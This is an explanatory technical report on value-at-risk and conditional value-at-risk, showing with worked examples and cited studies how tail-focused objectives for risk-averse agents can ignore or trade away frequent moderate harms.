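# Tail-focused risk measures that ignore frequent moderate harms

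## What value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk measure

Value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) each summarize a range of possible losses as a single number, focusing on the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% or 1%. Banks and insurers have used them for decades, and researchers have more recently included them in the objectives of automated agents, in the reasonable hope that the agents will avoid disasters. But an objective built from the worst 5% of outcomes ignores the other 95%, which can include a lot of harm from frequent, moderate losses. An agent may let these losses accumulate in exchange for a slight improvement in its worst cases. Whether it does depends on exactly where the worst 5% begins, so the definitions need some care.

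### Losses, quantiles and the two measures

Take a firm that runs a delivery robot. The robot follows a *policy*, a rule for choosing its actions: which street to take, how fast to go, when to wait. A policy does not settle what happens on any one day, because traffic and weather vary. It does settle how likely each size of loss is, where a *loss* is the harm or cost of one outcome written as a number, larger being worse. These probabilities together make up the policy's loss distribution. Suppose it looks like this:

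| Loss in one day | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 20 | 8% |
| 100 | 2% |

The *expected loss* is the average loss over all outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Here it is 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 3.6 a day. The middling days account for 1.6 of that and the terrible ones for 2.0.

The 0.90-*quantile* of a loss distribution is the smallest loss with at least 90% of the probability at or below it. The robot's loss is 0 on 90% of days and at most 20 on 98% of days, so its 0.90-quantile is 0 and its 0.95-quantile is 20. VaR is a quantile chosen near the bad end of the distribution. If α is the share of worst outcomes of interest (the *tail level*), then VaR is the smallest loss that the policy has at least a 1−α probability of not exceeding. At α = 5%, the robot's VaR is 20. As Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002) point out in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*,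 VaR gives no indication of how large the losses beyond it are.

CVaR is the average loss over the worst α share of outcomes, called the *tail*. For the robot at α = 5%, CVaR is the average loss over the worst five days in a hundred.

### When the boundary cuts through a block

Line up a hundred typical days from worst to best and take the first five. Two of them are the days with a loss of 100. The other three have to come from the block of eight days with a loss of 20, and it makes no difference which three. So

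CVaR = (2 × 100 + 3 × 20) / 5 = 52.

Hand calculations tend to go wrong at that block because two shortcuts look just as good as the correct method. The first averages the losses strictly above VaR. Only the two days at 100 qualify, so the result is 100, which is the average of the worst 2%. The second averages the losses at or above VaR. This adds all eight days at 20, so the result is 36, which is the average of the worst 10%. Rockafellar and Uryasev call these quantities "upper" and "lower" CVaR and prove that the true value lies strictly between them whenever the boundary falls inside a block and some larger loss is possible. They say that CVaR "splits the atom", where an atom is a single loss value with positive probability, because the calculation takes just enough of that probability to fill the tail.

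Written for any distribution of a loss L, with P for probability, the rule is

CVaR = (1/α) × [ sum of (loss × probability) over losses above VaR + VaR × (α − P(L > VaR)) ].

The first term covers all outcomes worse than VaR, and the second fills the rest of the α share with outcomes equal to VaR. For the robot, this gives (2.0 + 20 × 0.03) / 0.05 = 52, the same value as before.

As α rises from 5% to 10%, CVaR falls gradually from 52 to 36. The average of losses at or above VaR stays at 36 until α reaches exactly 10%, when it drops to 3.6. At that point VaR is 0, so every day counts as "at or above VaR" and the average equals the expected loss. A reviewer who used this average as a shortcut for CVaR could see a tenfold change in reported risk because someone rounded α. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR, which they call expected shortfall, changes continuously with α and never falls as α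 shrinks.

With simulated outcomes, the correct way to estimate CVaR is also the easiest, which is to sort the n runs by loss and average the worst nα of them (rounding down). Ties at the boundary need no special treatment. Acerbi and Tasche show that this average converges to the true CVaR as n grows, whatever the distribution. VaR estimated from the same sorted list may not converge. For the robot at α = 10%, the VaR estimate would keep switching between 0 and 20 however long the simulation ran.

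For a smooth distribution, in which no single loss has positive probability, the shortcuts agree with the definition, which is why many papers simply define CVaR as the average of losses at or beyond VaR. The results can differ when single losses have positive probability. This is the case for any distribution made of finitely many scenarios, and for many harms that people count or grade, such as the number of incidents in a week or a severity score from one to five.

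### Signs, levels and names

In this report, outcomes are losses and α is the share of worst outcomes, so α = 5% refers to the worst 5%. Much of the literature instead treats outcomes as gains, defines α as the share of outcomes outside the tail (95% in this example), or both.

Research on investment, and much of the research on agents that maximise reward, uses returns instead of losses, so low values are bad and the tail is on the left. The CVaR of a return is then often an average for which higher is better. Acerbi and Tasche start from profits but negate the final result, which turns it back into a loss.

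The level may also be reversed, because many authors quote a *confidence level*, 1−α, and quite a few of them write it as α. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's 2002 paper, the worst 5% corresponds to α = 0.95. Their earlier paper, *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (1999, published in the *Journal of Risk* in 2000), uses β for the confidence level and α for a loss threshold, including VaR. A figure of 0.95 or 0.99 is nearly always a confidence level, but a figure like 0.7 could be either a confidence level or the share of outcomes counted. A safe test is to push the parameter to each end of its range. CVaR becomes the ordinary average over all outcomes at the end where the share counted reaches 100%.

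The names are as inconsistent as the letters. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, conditional tail expectation (mostly by North American actuaries) and Tail VaR (mostly by European ones). Some names have more than one meaning. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's first paper, "mean excess loss" is a synonym for CVaR. In their second, it is the average amount by which losses above VaR exceed VaR, which is 80 in the robot example, where CVaR is 52. The only way to tell which quantity a paper uses is to check its formula.

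### From a bank's daily figure to the coherence axioms

Dowd and Blake (2006), in *After VaR*, trace VaR to the late 1970s and 1980s, when large financial institutions began building models to add up their risks across the whole firm. The best-known system, JP Morgan's, was running by around 1990. It used estimates of how much the returns on different instruments varied, and how far they moved together, to calculate the most the whole bank was likely to lose over the next trading day, at 95% confidence. VaR was attractive because it applied to any portfolio and gave the result as an amount of money, whereas older measures each applied to one type of asset, such as bonds, shares or options, and had their own units. By the mid-1990s VaR was the dominant measure in financial risk management, and regulators had begun to write it into their rules.

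The theoretical objection arrived at the end of that decade. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked what anyone should demand of a risk measure in the first place, and gave the name "coherent" to a measure with four properties. In terms of losses:

- *Monotonicity*: if one policy loses at least as much as another in every eventuality, its risk is at least as high.
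- *Subadditivity*: the risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.
- *Positive homogeneity*: doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- *Translation invariance*: adding a certain loss of some amount to every outcome adds that amount to the risk.

VaR fails the second axiom. Dowd and Blake give an example with two bonds, each of which has an independent 4% chance of defaulting and costs its holder 100 if it does. At α = 5%, each bond alone has a VaR of 0 because its chance of default is below 5%. For the pair, the chance of at least one default is 7.84%, so the VaR is 100, more than the sum of the separate VaRs. In a talk also called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Heath said that using VaR can discourage diversification and that VaR does not let a firm divide a risk limit among its activities. In the bond example, CVaR is 80 for each bond and 103.2 for the pair,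 well under the sum of 160. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR satisfies all four axioms for every distribution with a finite average loss, provided the block at the boundary is split properly. The two shortcuts do not always satisfy all four.

Dowd and Blake note that averaging the tail had antecedents in German actuarial writing of the mid-nineteenth century. The axioms gave a reason to prefer it to VaR, but they are a fairly modest test, and one gap in them matters a great deal for frequent moderate harms. Monotonicity requires only that the measured risk not fall when losses get worse, so it can stay the same. CVaR is coherent, yet its value at 5% would still be 52 if some of the robot's harmless days became days with a loss of 10.

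### Minimising the tail average

CVaR might have remained a reporting figure if it had been as awkward to minimise as VaR. VaR calculated from scenarios can have many local minima, so an optimiser may settle on a poor solution with no sign that a better one exists. CVaR looks worse still at first, since one apparently has to find VaR before averaging what lies beyond it. Rockafellar and Uryasev got round this with an auxiliary function of a trial threshold c:

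F(c) = c + (1/α) × (average of the amount by which losses exceed c, counting zero when they do not).

The lowest value of F is the CVaR, and the c at which F reaches it is the VaR (the smallest such c, if there are several). Raising c by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts P(L > c)/α from the second, so F falls as long as more than an α share of outcomes lies above c, and it stops falling at VaR. For the robot at α = 5%, F is 72 at c = 0, 52 at c = 20 and 100 at c = 100.

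An optimiser can therefore search over decisions and c at the same time, without computing VaR separately. If the loss is a convex function of the decision and the permitted decisions form a convex set, the joint problem is convex, so any local minimum is global. If there are also finitely many scenarios and the losses are linear in the decision, the problem reduces to linear programming, which standard software can solve at very large scale. This convenience probably contributed as much to CVaR's adoption as the axioms did.

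When Rockafellar and Uryasev first applied the method to investment portfolios, they considered only portfolios whose expected return reached a set minimum, so the overall average still entered as a constraint. They showed that when losses follow a normal distribution and this constraint is binding, minimising VaR, CVaR or variance leads to the same portfolio (for α up to 50%). The choice of measure therefore hardly matters in the textbook case, but it starts to matter when distributions are skewed or lumpy. Both details are easy to overlook when the method is applied in other fields.

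Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, apply these measures to agents rather than portfolios. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that moves from state to state, choosing an action and incurring a cost in each. The loss is the sum of those costs over a run, usually with later costs discounted. It varies from run to run, so each policy has a loss distribution, as a portfolio does. A *risk-neutral agent* minimises the expected loss. A *risk-averse agent* has an objective that gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability, and the kind discussed here minimises VaR or, far more often, CVaR, which is the average loss over its worst runs rather than all of them. Earlier researchers had already applied Rockafellar and Uryasev's method to sequential decisions. They found that the best policy for CVaR may have to depend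 on the cost accumulated so far as well as the agent's present situation, since a run that has gone badly is more likely to end in the tail. Chow and Ghavamzadeh contributed learning algorithms that use sampled runs to estimate how a small change in the policy would change the objective, and adjust the policy accordingly. Their agent still minimises expected cost, but must keep CVaR under a set limit. If it minimised CVaR alone, its objective would no longer take ordinary runs into account.

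## Working out which harms the measure ignores and which it will trade for

Writing CVaR as a weighted average and looking at where the weights are zero helps show how much worse an agent's ordinary runs can get before its CVaR changes.

### The weight on each quantile

Write q(u) for the u-quantile of a policy's losses. As u goes from 0 to 1, q(u) runs through every loss the policy can produce, from the smallest to the largest, and stays at each one for a stretch equal to its probability. The average of q(u) over the whole range is therefore the expected loss. CVaR is the average over the last stretch only:

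CVaR = (1/α) × (area under q(u) between u = 1−α and u = 1).

For the delivery robot at α = 5%, q(u) is 20 for u between 0.95 and 0.98 and 100 for u between 0.98 and 1, which gives the same CVaR of 52 as before.

A risk measure's *weight function* is the weight it gives to each quantile. The expected loss gives every quantile a weight of 1. CVaR gives a weight of 1/α to quantiles in the tail (20, at α = 5%) and zero to the rest. VaR puts all its weight on a single quantile. Acerbi (2001), in *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures*, proved that a weighted average of quantiles is coherent exactly when the weights are never negative, add up to one and never fall as the losses get worse. VaR is not coherent because its weight falls back to zero for losses beyond its one quantile. CVaR is coherent because its weight only rises, from zero to 1/α, as losses get worse. The coherence axioms therefore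 allow a measure to give zero weight to 95% of outcomes. Acerbi noted that an investor who wants to distinguish portfolios that differ only outside the tail needs a weight above zero everywhere, which CVaR has only when α is 100%.

CVaR gives no weight to the quantiles below 1−α, so they can all rise as far as VaR without changing CVaR. If each of the robot's harmless days instead had a loss of 20, its expected loss would rise sixfold, from 3.6 to 21.6, while VaR stayed at 20 and CVaR at 52.

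A loss that rises past VaR does enter the tail, but CVaR then reflects only the excess over VaR. If one harmless day in a hundred became a day with a loss of 30, it would replace a day with a loss of 20 among the worst five, and the average of those five would rise from 52 to 54. The agent would be penalized for only 10 of the 30 units of new harm.

There is a quick way to put a number on this allowance. The expected loss is α × CVaR plus (1−α) × the average loss outside the tail, and that last average can never exceed VaR. So the highest expected loss compatible with a given VaR and CVaR is

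α × CVaR + (1−α) × VaR.

For the robot this is 0.05 × 52 + 0.95 × 20 = 21.6. Subtracting the actual expected loss of 3.6 leaves 18 a day, the average harm the robot could add without changing its score. A reviewer needs only three reported figures for this calculation. If VaR is zero and losses cannot be negative, the allowance is zero because all the harm is already in the tail. The allowance is large when large harms are common enough to reach the boundary.

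In training, the zero weight often means that the algorithm discards runs. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) describes the standard policy-gradient method for CVaR, which samples a batch of N runs and updates the policy using only the αN worst. With 1,000 runs and α = 5%, the outcomes of the other 950 are used only to establish that those runs were not among the worst. The paper's proposed method learns from fewer samples but keeps the same objective, so a better optimiser of this kind would still ignore moderate harms outside the tail.

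CVaR can also appear as a limit instead of an objective. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent maximises reward while keeping the CVaR of a separate cost under control. This looks safer than minimising CVaR alone, and it is if the reward already includes the harms in question. But a moderate harm that appears only in the cost counts nowhere unless it reaches the tail. (The paper's formulas use α both for the share of worst outcomes and for the confidence level, so at 0.05 one covers the worst 5% and the other the worst 95%.)

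### Other measures with the same gap

A more sophisticated statistic of the worst outcomes would not help, as Liu and Wang (2020) explain in *A Theory for Measures of Tail Risk*. They define a *tail risk measure* as one that gives the same value to any two loss distributions that agree beyond a chosen quantile. VaR and CVaR meet this definition, but the expected loss does not.

Liu and Wang show that every measure in this class can be built by applying an ordinary risk measure to the tail alone. The mean of the tail gives CVaR, and the smallest loss in the tail gives VaR, apart from technicalities at the boundary. *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several others from the literature. The tail standard deviation, for instance, adds a penalty for how widely the worst losses spread. A designer may well want that, but the measure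 still ignores harms below the quantile. Liu and Wang also prove that CVaR is the lowest of all the coherent measures that depend on the same tail. Replacing it with another of these coherent measures therefore gives a risk figure at least as high, which may look more cautious even though the new figure includes no more of the ordinary harms.

They explain that regulators accept such measures because, for a bank, the part of the distribution outside the tail typically represents profit. A regulator who wants the bank to survive can reasonably say "we do not care about how much profit it makes in a good day". This reasoning assumes that days outside the tail are good. When outcomes are harms, a day outside the tail may just be a day with a smaller harm, so the case for leaving it out is much weaker.

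Fairbrother, Turner and Wallace (2015), in *Problem-driven scenario generation*, give a test for whether two distributions have the same tail. Their cumulative probabilities must match from VaR upward, and the second distribution must have less than 1−α of its probability below VaR. People who work with smooth distributions can forget the second condition (Fissler and colleagues state the test without it), but it matters when losses are discrete. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance of losing 100 and a 1% chance of losing 20. Its cumulative probabilities match the original robot's from 20 upward, but 97% of its days are harmless. Its worst five days in 100 therefore include two harmless ones, and its CVaR is 44, not 52.

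To make practical use of the gap, Fairbrother and colleagues define a *risk region*, which contains every scenario whose loss reaches VaR under at least one available decision. Under fairly mild conditions, merging all the other scenarios into a single point doesn't change the CVaR of any decision. Their sampling method draws scenarios until enough fall in the risk region and merges the rest. In tests on portfolio selection, this gave better and more stable solutions than ordinary random sampling with the same number of scenarios.

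A reviewer can also use the idea in reverse, because the scenarios that could safely be merged are those in which nothing the agent can do affects its score. There are fewer of these scenarios as α rises. There are also fewer when the agent gains new options, since a new policy may push a previously irrelevant scenario into the tail. Checking which scenarios fall outside the tail under the agent's current policy is therefore not enough.

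### What the agent gains by preventing a moderate loss

An objective that doesn't penalize additional harm also gives no credit for removing it. In *A Risk Measure That Goes Beyond Coherence* (2001), the actuary Shaun Wang (not the Wang of Liu and Wang) made this criticism of both VaR and CVaR, which he called Tail-VaR. He worked out an example in *A Set of New Methods and Tools for Enterprise Risk Capital Management* (2002).

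In this example, an insurer must hold capital in proportion to its measured risk. It faces ten equally likely scenarios, with losses of $1, $2 and so on up to $10. Its risk manager can pay to eliminate every loss except the $10 one, and wants to know how much this would reduce the required capital. Doing so cuts the expected loss from $5.50 to $1.00. But the $10 scenario has a 10% chance of happening, so it alone makes up the worst 5% or 1% of outcomes. Tail-VaR therefore stays at $10, and the required capital does not fall.

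Wang proposed a measure that shifts weight towards the bad outcomes but leaves some on every outcome. When the nine losses are removed, it falls from $9.71 to $8.52 at the 99% level and from $9.12 to $6.42 at the 95% level, so the insurer again has an incentive to remove them. With $10 as the only loss left, a value of $8.52 means that the measure puts about 85% of its weight on that scenario and 15% on the other nine combined. The incentive at 99% is therefore weak, because removing the nine losses saves the insurer $4.50 on average but reduces its required capital by only $1.19.

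I think no real insurer would look at capital relief alone, because it also pays the claims, and the $4.50 would show up in its accounts even if the risk measure ignored it. That is a reason not to read Wang's example as a forecast of how insurers behave.

 But an agent whose whole objective is CVaR has no other set of accounts, and for that agent the $4.50 does not exist.

A risk measure is *strictly monotone* if it falls whenever losses fall in some outcomes with positive probability and rise in none. Shapiro and Ugurlu (2018) prove in *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* that such a measure must put positive weight on every outcome, so CVaR is not strictly monotone for any α below 100%.

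Any coherent measure equals the highest average loss across a set of permitted weightings. Suppose the weighting that gives the highest average puts zero weight on a certain event, and someone reduces the loss in that event by one unit. The average under that weighting stays the same, so the measure cannot fall. It cannot rise either, because no loss increased, so the improvement leaves the measure unchanged.

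They also show how this can affect a plan. A decision-maker has an equal chance of reaching a branch where each unit of some good costs 1 or a branch where it costs 4, and must then buy between one and two units. Buying one unit in either branch is best. But someone who judges plans by their worst case will rate a plan to buy two units in the cheap branch equally well, since the worst case is a cost of 4 either way. CVaR produces the same tie for any α up to 50%, because the expensive branch makes up the whole tail. The wasteful plan is therefore formally optimal, even though anyone who reached the cheap branch and reconsidered the choice would reject it.

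### Four policies compared

Ties are only half of the problem, because an agent can break them in the wrong direction. Consider four policies at α = 5%, where a loss of 100 is a disaster and a loss of 9 or 10 is a moderate harm:

| Policy | Losses in one period | Expected loss | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 with probability 2%, 10 with 5%, otherwise 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 46 |
| B | 100 with probability 2%, 10 with 60%, otherwise 0 | 8.0 | 10 | 46 |
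| C | 100 with probability 1.9%, 10 with 60%, otherwise 0 | 7.9 | 10 | 44.2 |
| D | 100 with probability 2%, 9 with 98% | 10.82 | 9 | 45.4 |

Policy A has by far the lowest expected loss. On CVaR it ties for last place.

The only difference between A and B is that the moderate harm is twelve times as common in B. In both cases the worst five periods in a hundred consist of two disasters and three moderate harms, so CVaR is (2 × 100 + 3 × 10) / 5 = 46. An agent that minimises either CVaR or VaR is indifferent between the two policies, and which one it ends up with may depend on something arbitrary, such as where the optimiser started.

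C has the moderate harms of B but makes disasters very slightly rarer. That small reduction is enough for the agent to prefer C to A, although C's expected loss is more than three times as high.

D is odder, because both VaR and CVaR rank it as less risky than A. It has exactly as many disasters as A, but it replaces A's occasional harm of 10 with a harm of 9 in all the remaining periods. Out of a hundred periods, 93 go from no loss to a loss of 9, and five go from 10 to 9. CVaR reflects only the one-unit improvement in three of those five. Someone who preferred D to A based on how bad each loss is would have to mind the step from 9 to 10 at least 18.6 times as much as the step from 0 to 9 (93 periods against 5).

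These rankings are all for α = 5%, and some of them change at other levels.

### The exchange rate between disasters and moderate harms

Over 1,000 periods, policy A produces on average 20 disasters and 50 moderate harms, while policy C produces 19 disasters and 600 moderate harms. Switching from A to C avoids one disaster, a loss of 100, but causes 550 more moderate harms with a loss of 10 each, for a total of 5,500.

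The rate isn't fixed at 550 and can be much higher. The extra moderate harms don't raise CVaR, as the tie between A and B shows, so the agent will accept them in exchange for any reduction in disasters. If C cut the probability of disaster only from 2% to 1.999%, its CVaR would be 45.98 and the agent would still prefer it to A. It would then cause 55,000 extra moderate harms for each disaster avoided. The number is limited only by how many harmless periods remain in which the agent could cause moderate harm.

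Switching to C makes sense only if a disaster is more than 550 times as bad as a moderate harm, and the loss scale makes it only ten times as bad. Someone might accept the higher ratio if the disaster is a death and the moderate harm is a late parcel. Recording the disaster as a loss of 6,000 would express that belief directly, and a risk-neutral agent would then choose C too. That agent would still refuse to cause 55,000 late parcels to prevent one death, whereas the CVaR agent would accept. Whoever sets the objective would benefit from working out the implied ratio for a few realistic pairs of policies and asking whether anyone would approve it.

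Another way of calculating CVaR makes it clearer why the rate has no ceiling. It splits losses into layers, here the first 10 units and the 90 units from there up to 100. Each layer's weight is the probability that the loss exceeds the bottom of the layer, divided by α and capped at 1. CVaR is the sum of each layer's thickness times its weight. Under policy A, 7% of periods have a loss above zero. This is more than the α of 5%, so the first layer has a weight of 1 and contributes 10. The loss exceeds 10 in 2% of periods, so the second layer has a weight of 0.4 and contributes 36. The total is 46.

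The first layer's probability is 7% under A and 62% under B, but the cap already applies at 7%. CVaR therefore counts the moderate harm in policy A as if it happened in every period, so it is a little unfair to say that CVaR overlooks it. CVaR gives the harm no more weight under B, where it happens far more often.

Actuaries call the rule that turns real probabilities into counted ones a *distortion function*. CVaR's rises in a straight line until the real probability reaches α, then stays flat. In *Distortion risk measures. Coherence and stochastic dominance*, Wirch and Hardy (2006) prove that a measure of this type must have a strictly concave distortion function, one that keeps bending with no straight or flat stretches, to always give a strictly better score to a policy that every risk-averse person would choose. Every risk-averse person would choose A over B, but CVaR gives them the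 same score because of the flat stretch.

The straight stretch also makes the agent risk-neutral inside the tail, where CVaR treats one loss of 100 as exactly as bad as ten losses of 10. Wang gives an example of two portfolios with the same Tail-VaR of $3.00 at the 99% level. One has a 0.5% chance of losing $5, the other a 0.2% chance of losing $11, and most of their remaining losses are $1. His own measure gives the first $2.59 and the second $3.89. CVaR may therefore also fall short for people who choose it because they especially fear the very worst outcome.

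### The limits of the criticism

CVaR counts a frequent harm in full when it adds the same amount to every outcome, because CVaR is translation invariant. Adding 9 to every outcome of policy A, disasters included, raises its CVaR from 46 to 55. Policy D avoids this increase because its harm of 9 does not fall on the periods that already have a disaster.

In the four policies, no period has both a disaster and a moderate harm. If the two instead occurred independently and their losses added up, some periods would have a loss of 110. Raising the frequency of the moderate harm from 5% of periods to 60% would then increase the expected loss by 5.5, just as it does between A and B, but CVaR would also rise, from 46.2 to 48.4. That increase of 2.2 is 40% of the increase in expected loss, because disasters make up two-fifths of the tail and the extra moderate harm adds to the losses in those periods.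 CVaR therefore counts part of the harm from a robot that blocks the pavement all day, including on days when it also hits someone, but may count none of it if the robot blocks the pavement only on days when it hits no one.

An agent that minimises CVaR will also never strictly prefer a policy that is as bad or worse at every quantile. CVaR is an average of quantiles with no negative weights, so raising quantiles cannot lower it. At best, the worse policy ties, as B does with A. When the agent strictly prefers a policy with more moderate harm, that policy is better somewhere in the tail, even if only slightly. For example, C has fewer disasters than A, and D's moderate harms are slightly milder.

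This reassurance does not extend to the shortcut that averages all losses at or above VaR. Daníelsson, Jorgensen and colleagues (2006), in *Consistent Measures of Risk*, compared several measures of downside risk and found that all of them respect this kind of dominance except tail conditional expectation, another name for the shortcut. (Acerbi also calls it CVaR, and keeps "expected shortfall" for the correct version.) In the four-policy example, the shortcut gives 35.7 for A, 12.9 for B and 10.8 for D, because averaging in many ordinary harms lowers the result even though the disasters remain. An agent with this objective would seek out more moderate harm, not just ignore it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* defines CVaR as the shortcut, which matters if the costs come in blocks.

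The criticism is also weak when losses follow a normal distribution. At α = 5%, CVaR is then the mean plus 2.06 times the standard deviation, so an extra unit of average loss raises CVaR by one unit. The agent will still accept a higher average in return for less variation, but at a fixed rate of at most 2.06 units of mean per unit of standard deviation, which a designer can accept or reject in advance. It cannot add harm to the ordinary outcomes without moving the tail, because the mean and standard deviation fully determine a normal distribution, and changing either one moves the tail.

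An agent can arrive at policies like B, C and D only if it can change the shape of its loss distribution, as many precautions do. A robot that stops whenever someone comes within three metres will have a few more irritating days and may have slightly fewer terrible ones. The irritation falls mostly on days when nothing would have gone wrong anyway, and CVaR gives those days zero weight. If the robot can choose how cautious to be and its objective is CVaR alone, it has no reason to choose a sensible stopping distance.

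## Measuring how much average harm a tail-optimal plan leaves in place

Policies A to D are made-up examples, with numbers chosen to suit the argument. In a realistic problem, the policy with the lowest CVaR might waste a little or a lot in ordinary runs. Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues (2022), in *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs*, measured this waste in four simulated problems. They solved each problem for the lowest CVaR, for the lowest expected cost, and for the lowest expected cost that keeps the CVaR at its minimum. Comparing the three solutions shows how much of the extra average cost is needed to minimise the CVaR and how much could be avoided without raising it.

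All four problems are MDPs with a known model, so the agent can work out its whole policy (a *plan*) in advance instead of learning by trial and error. A run ends when the agent reaches a goal state, and the loss is the total cost up to that point.

### An adversary with a limited budget

The study builds on a planner from *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015), by Chow, Tamar and colleagues, that minimises CVaR by treating the problem as a game. The agent chooses actions to keep the total cost low, and an imaginary adversary changes the probabilities to raise it. The adversary can multiply the probability of any history (the sequence of states and actions in a run) by up to 1/α, which is 50 when α = 2%, as long as the probabilities still add up to one.

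The adversary maximizes expected cost by multiplying the probability of every history whose cost exceeds VaR by the full 1/α. To offset this increase, it sets the probability of every history whose cost is below VaR to zero. Histories whose cost equals VaR get whatever multiple makes the probabilities sum to one. These multiples match CVaR's weights, so the expected cost under the altered probabilities is the CVaR, and histories whose cost is below VaR contribute nothing to it.

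The planner keeps a number y, which starts at α. After each action, the adversary multiplies the probability of each possible next state by a factor between 0 and 1/y, and the planner then multiplies y by the factor for the state that occurs. The product of the factors over a whole run therefore cannot exceed 1/α.

A factor of zero makes y zero, which removes the limit of 1/y and lets the adversary send the agent to the worst possible next state for the rest of the run. The planner therefore chooses the actions with the lowest worst-case cost. This caution is an unintended result of the algebra, and it doesn't affect the CVaR because the adversary has already given that branch zero probability. But the real environment uses the original probabilities, and at α = 2% these branches can make up as much as 98% of the agent's runs.

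### What the agent may do outside the tail

Rigter and colleagues prove two results about these branches. Their Proposition 2 is that if an agent following a CVaR-optimal plan reaches a point to which the adversary gives zero probability, continuing with that plan guarantees a total cost no higher than VaR, and other ways of continuing may do so too. The adversary multiplies the probability of any finished run that costs more than VaR by the full factor of 1/α, so a run with zero weight must cost VaR or less.

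By Proposition 3, the agent can then switch to any other continuation with the same guarantee without changing the CVaR. The switch adds no losses above VaR, so the CVaR can't rise, and the plan was already optimal, so the CVaR can't fall. The guarantee must cover every possible outcome, however unlikely.

They illustrate this with an example at α = 10%. A run has a 90% chance of entering a good branch and a 10% chance of entering a bad branch that costs 10. The adversary multiplies the chance of the bad branch by ten, which makes it certain, so the lowest achievable CVaR is 10. In the good branch, the agent can choose action c, d or e. Action c can lead to a total cost of 20, which would raise the CVaR above 10. Actions d and e never lead to a total above 10, so they tie at a CVaR of 10.

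Action d has the lower expected cost, but the 2015 planner chooses e because its worst case is milder. Suppose e always costs 5, while d costs 1 in nine runs out of ten and 9 in the other. Choosing e avoids the cost of 9 but adds 4 to the cost of every other run, and the planner's objective doesn't count that increase.

The usual definition of VaR can make the rule too strict when the boundary falls exactly between two blocks of outcomes. Rigter and colleagues give the VaR in this example as 10. But exactly 90% of runs enter the good branch, so under the usual definition, the plan that uses e would have a VaR of only 5 with the invented costs. The rule would then forbid d, even though d leaves the CVaR at 10. The safe threshold in such cases is the lower end of the worse block.

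### Tail first, then average

To remedy this, Rigter and colleagues propose *lexicographic optimisation*, which ranks plans by one objective and uses another only to break ties. Their first objective is CVaR and their second is expected cost.

They first compute the plain CVaR plan and simulate it many times to estimate its VaR. For every state and action, they then calculate the highest cost that could still follow if the agent did its best to limit the damage but had the worst possible luck at every step. A second plan minimises expected cost using only actions for which this figure plus the cost so far is no more than VaR. During a run, the agent follows the plain CVaR plan until it reaches a state where the adversary's factor is zero, then switches to the second plan.

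This two-stage plan took 5% to 30% more computing time than the plain one in three of the problems. In the fourth, inventory control, it took about 13.5 hours instead of 5.5.

One advantage of the method is that nobody has to choose a weight for the average or a limit for the CVaR. Rigter and colleagues point out that a suitable limit can be hard to find, since it has to be achievable and match the user's level of caution. The drawback is that the method gives the tail strict priority, so it won't accept any increase in tail risk to reduce average harm. A lexicographic agent would choose policy A over policy B, but it would choose C over A, even though C causes 550 extra moderate harms for each disaster it avoids.

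The published algorithm also leaves some ties unbroken, because the agent considers expected cost only after a run has left the tail. If the agent's first move were to choose between A and B, they would tie on CVaR and nothing in the algorithm would favour A. A user can fix this by adding expected cost as a tie-breaker in the first stage too.

### Results in four simulated problems

Rigter and colleagues ran each plan 20,000 times in each of these problems:

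- *Inventory control.* A shop buys stock over ten stages while demand drifts up and down at random. Each item costs 1 to buy and sells for 3, and each unsold item costs 1 per stage to hold. The loss is 400, the maximum possible profit, minus the actual profit.
- *Betting game.* A player starts with 5 units of money and can bet up to 5 in each of ten rounds. The chance of winning the amount bet is 70%, the chance of a jackpot worth ten times the bet is 5%, and the chance of losing the bet is 25%. The loss is 100 minus the final amount of money.
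- *Deep sea treasure.* A submarine that doesn't always go where it is steered has 15 steps to reach one of several treasures. Travelling further can lead to a more valuable treasure but risks running out of time.
- *Road navigation.* A car crosses Los Angeles, with journey times based on data from 263 freeway traffic sensors and some added noise to represent rare traffic jams. The loss is the journey time in minutes.

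In the table, each set of three figures gives the plain CVaR plan, the two-stage plan and the risk-neutral plan, in that order.

| Problem | α | Mean cost | CVaR | Removable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory control | 2% | 286.18 / 250.38 / 235.62 | 386.49 / 386.92 / 416.42 | 71% |
| Deep sea treasure | 2% | 402.74 / 352.06 / 315.15 | 502.25 / 502.98 / 575.00 | 58% |
| Road navigation | 2% | 167.35 / 164.14 / 120.19 | 210.20 / 211.16 / 315.99 | 7% |
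| Betting game | 2% | 95.00 / 95.00 / 58.26 | 95.00 / 95.00 / 100.00 | 0% |
| Inventory control | 20% | 272.51 / 250.08 / 235.62 | 360.65 / 360.29 / 370.54 | 61% |
| Deep sea treasure | 20% | 349.45 / 340.12 / 315.15 | 422.29 / 422.80 / 453.07 | 27% |
| Road navigation | 20% | 134.12 / 132.77 / 120.19 | 172.05 / 171.58 / 217.86 | 10% |
| Betting game | 20% | 82.95 / 75.63 / 58.26 | 91.97 / 91.86 / 97.36 | 30% |

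This report calculated the last column from the paper's published means. It shows the share of the plain CVaR plan's extra average cost, relative to the risk-neutral plan, that the two-stage plan removes. For inventory control at α = 2%, the extra cost is 50.56. The two-stage plan removes 35.80 of it, or 71%, and the remaining 14.76 is the added average cost of a safer tail. The differences in CVaR between the plain and two-stage plans are all small enough to be sampling error.

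The shop's average profit was about 114 under the plain CVaR plan, 150 under the two-stage plan and 164 under the risk-neutral plan. In its worst 2% of runs, the shop averaged a profit of 13 or 14 under either CVaR plan and a loss of 16 under the risk-neutral plan. The shop therefore earned 36 less on average under the plain plan than under the two-stage plan, without doing any better in the worst runs.

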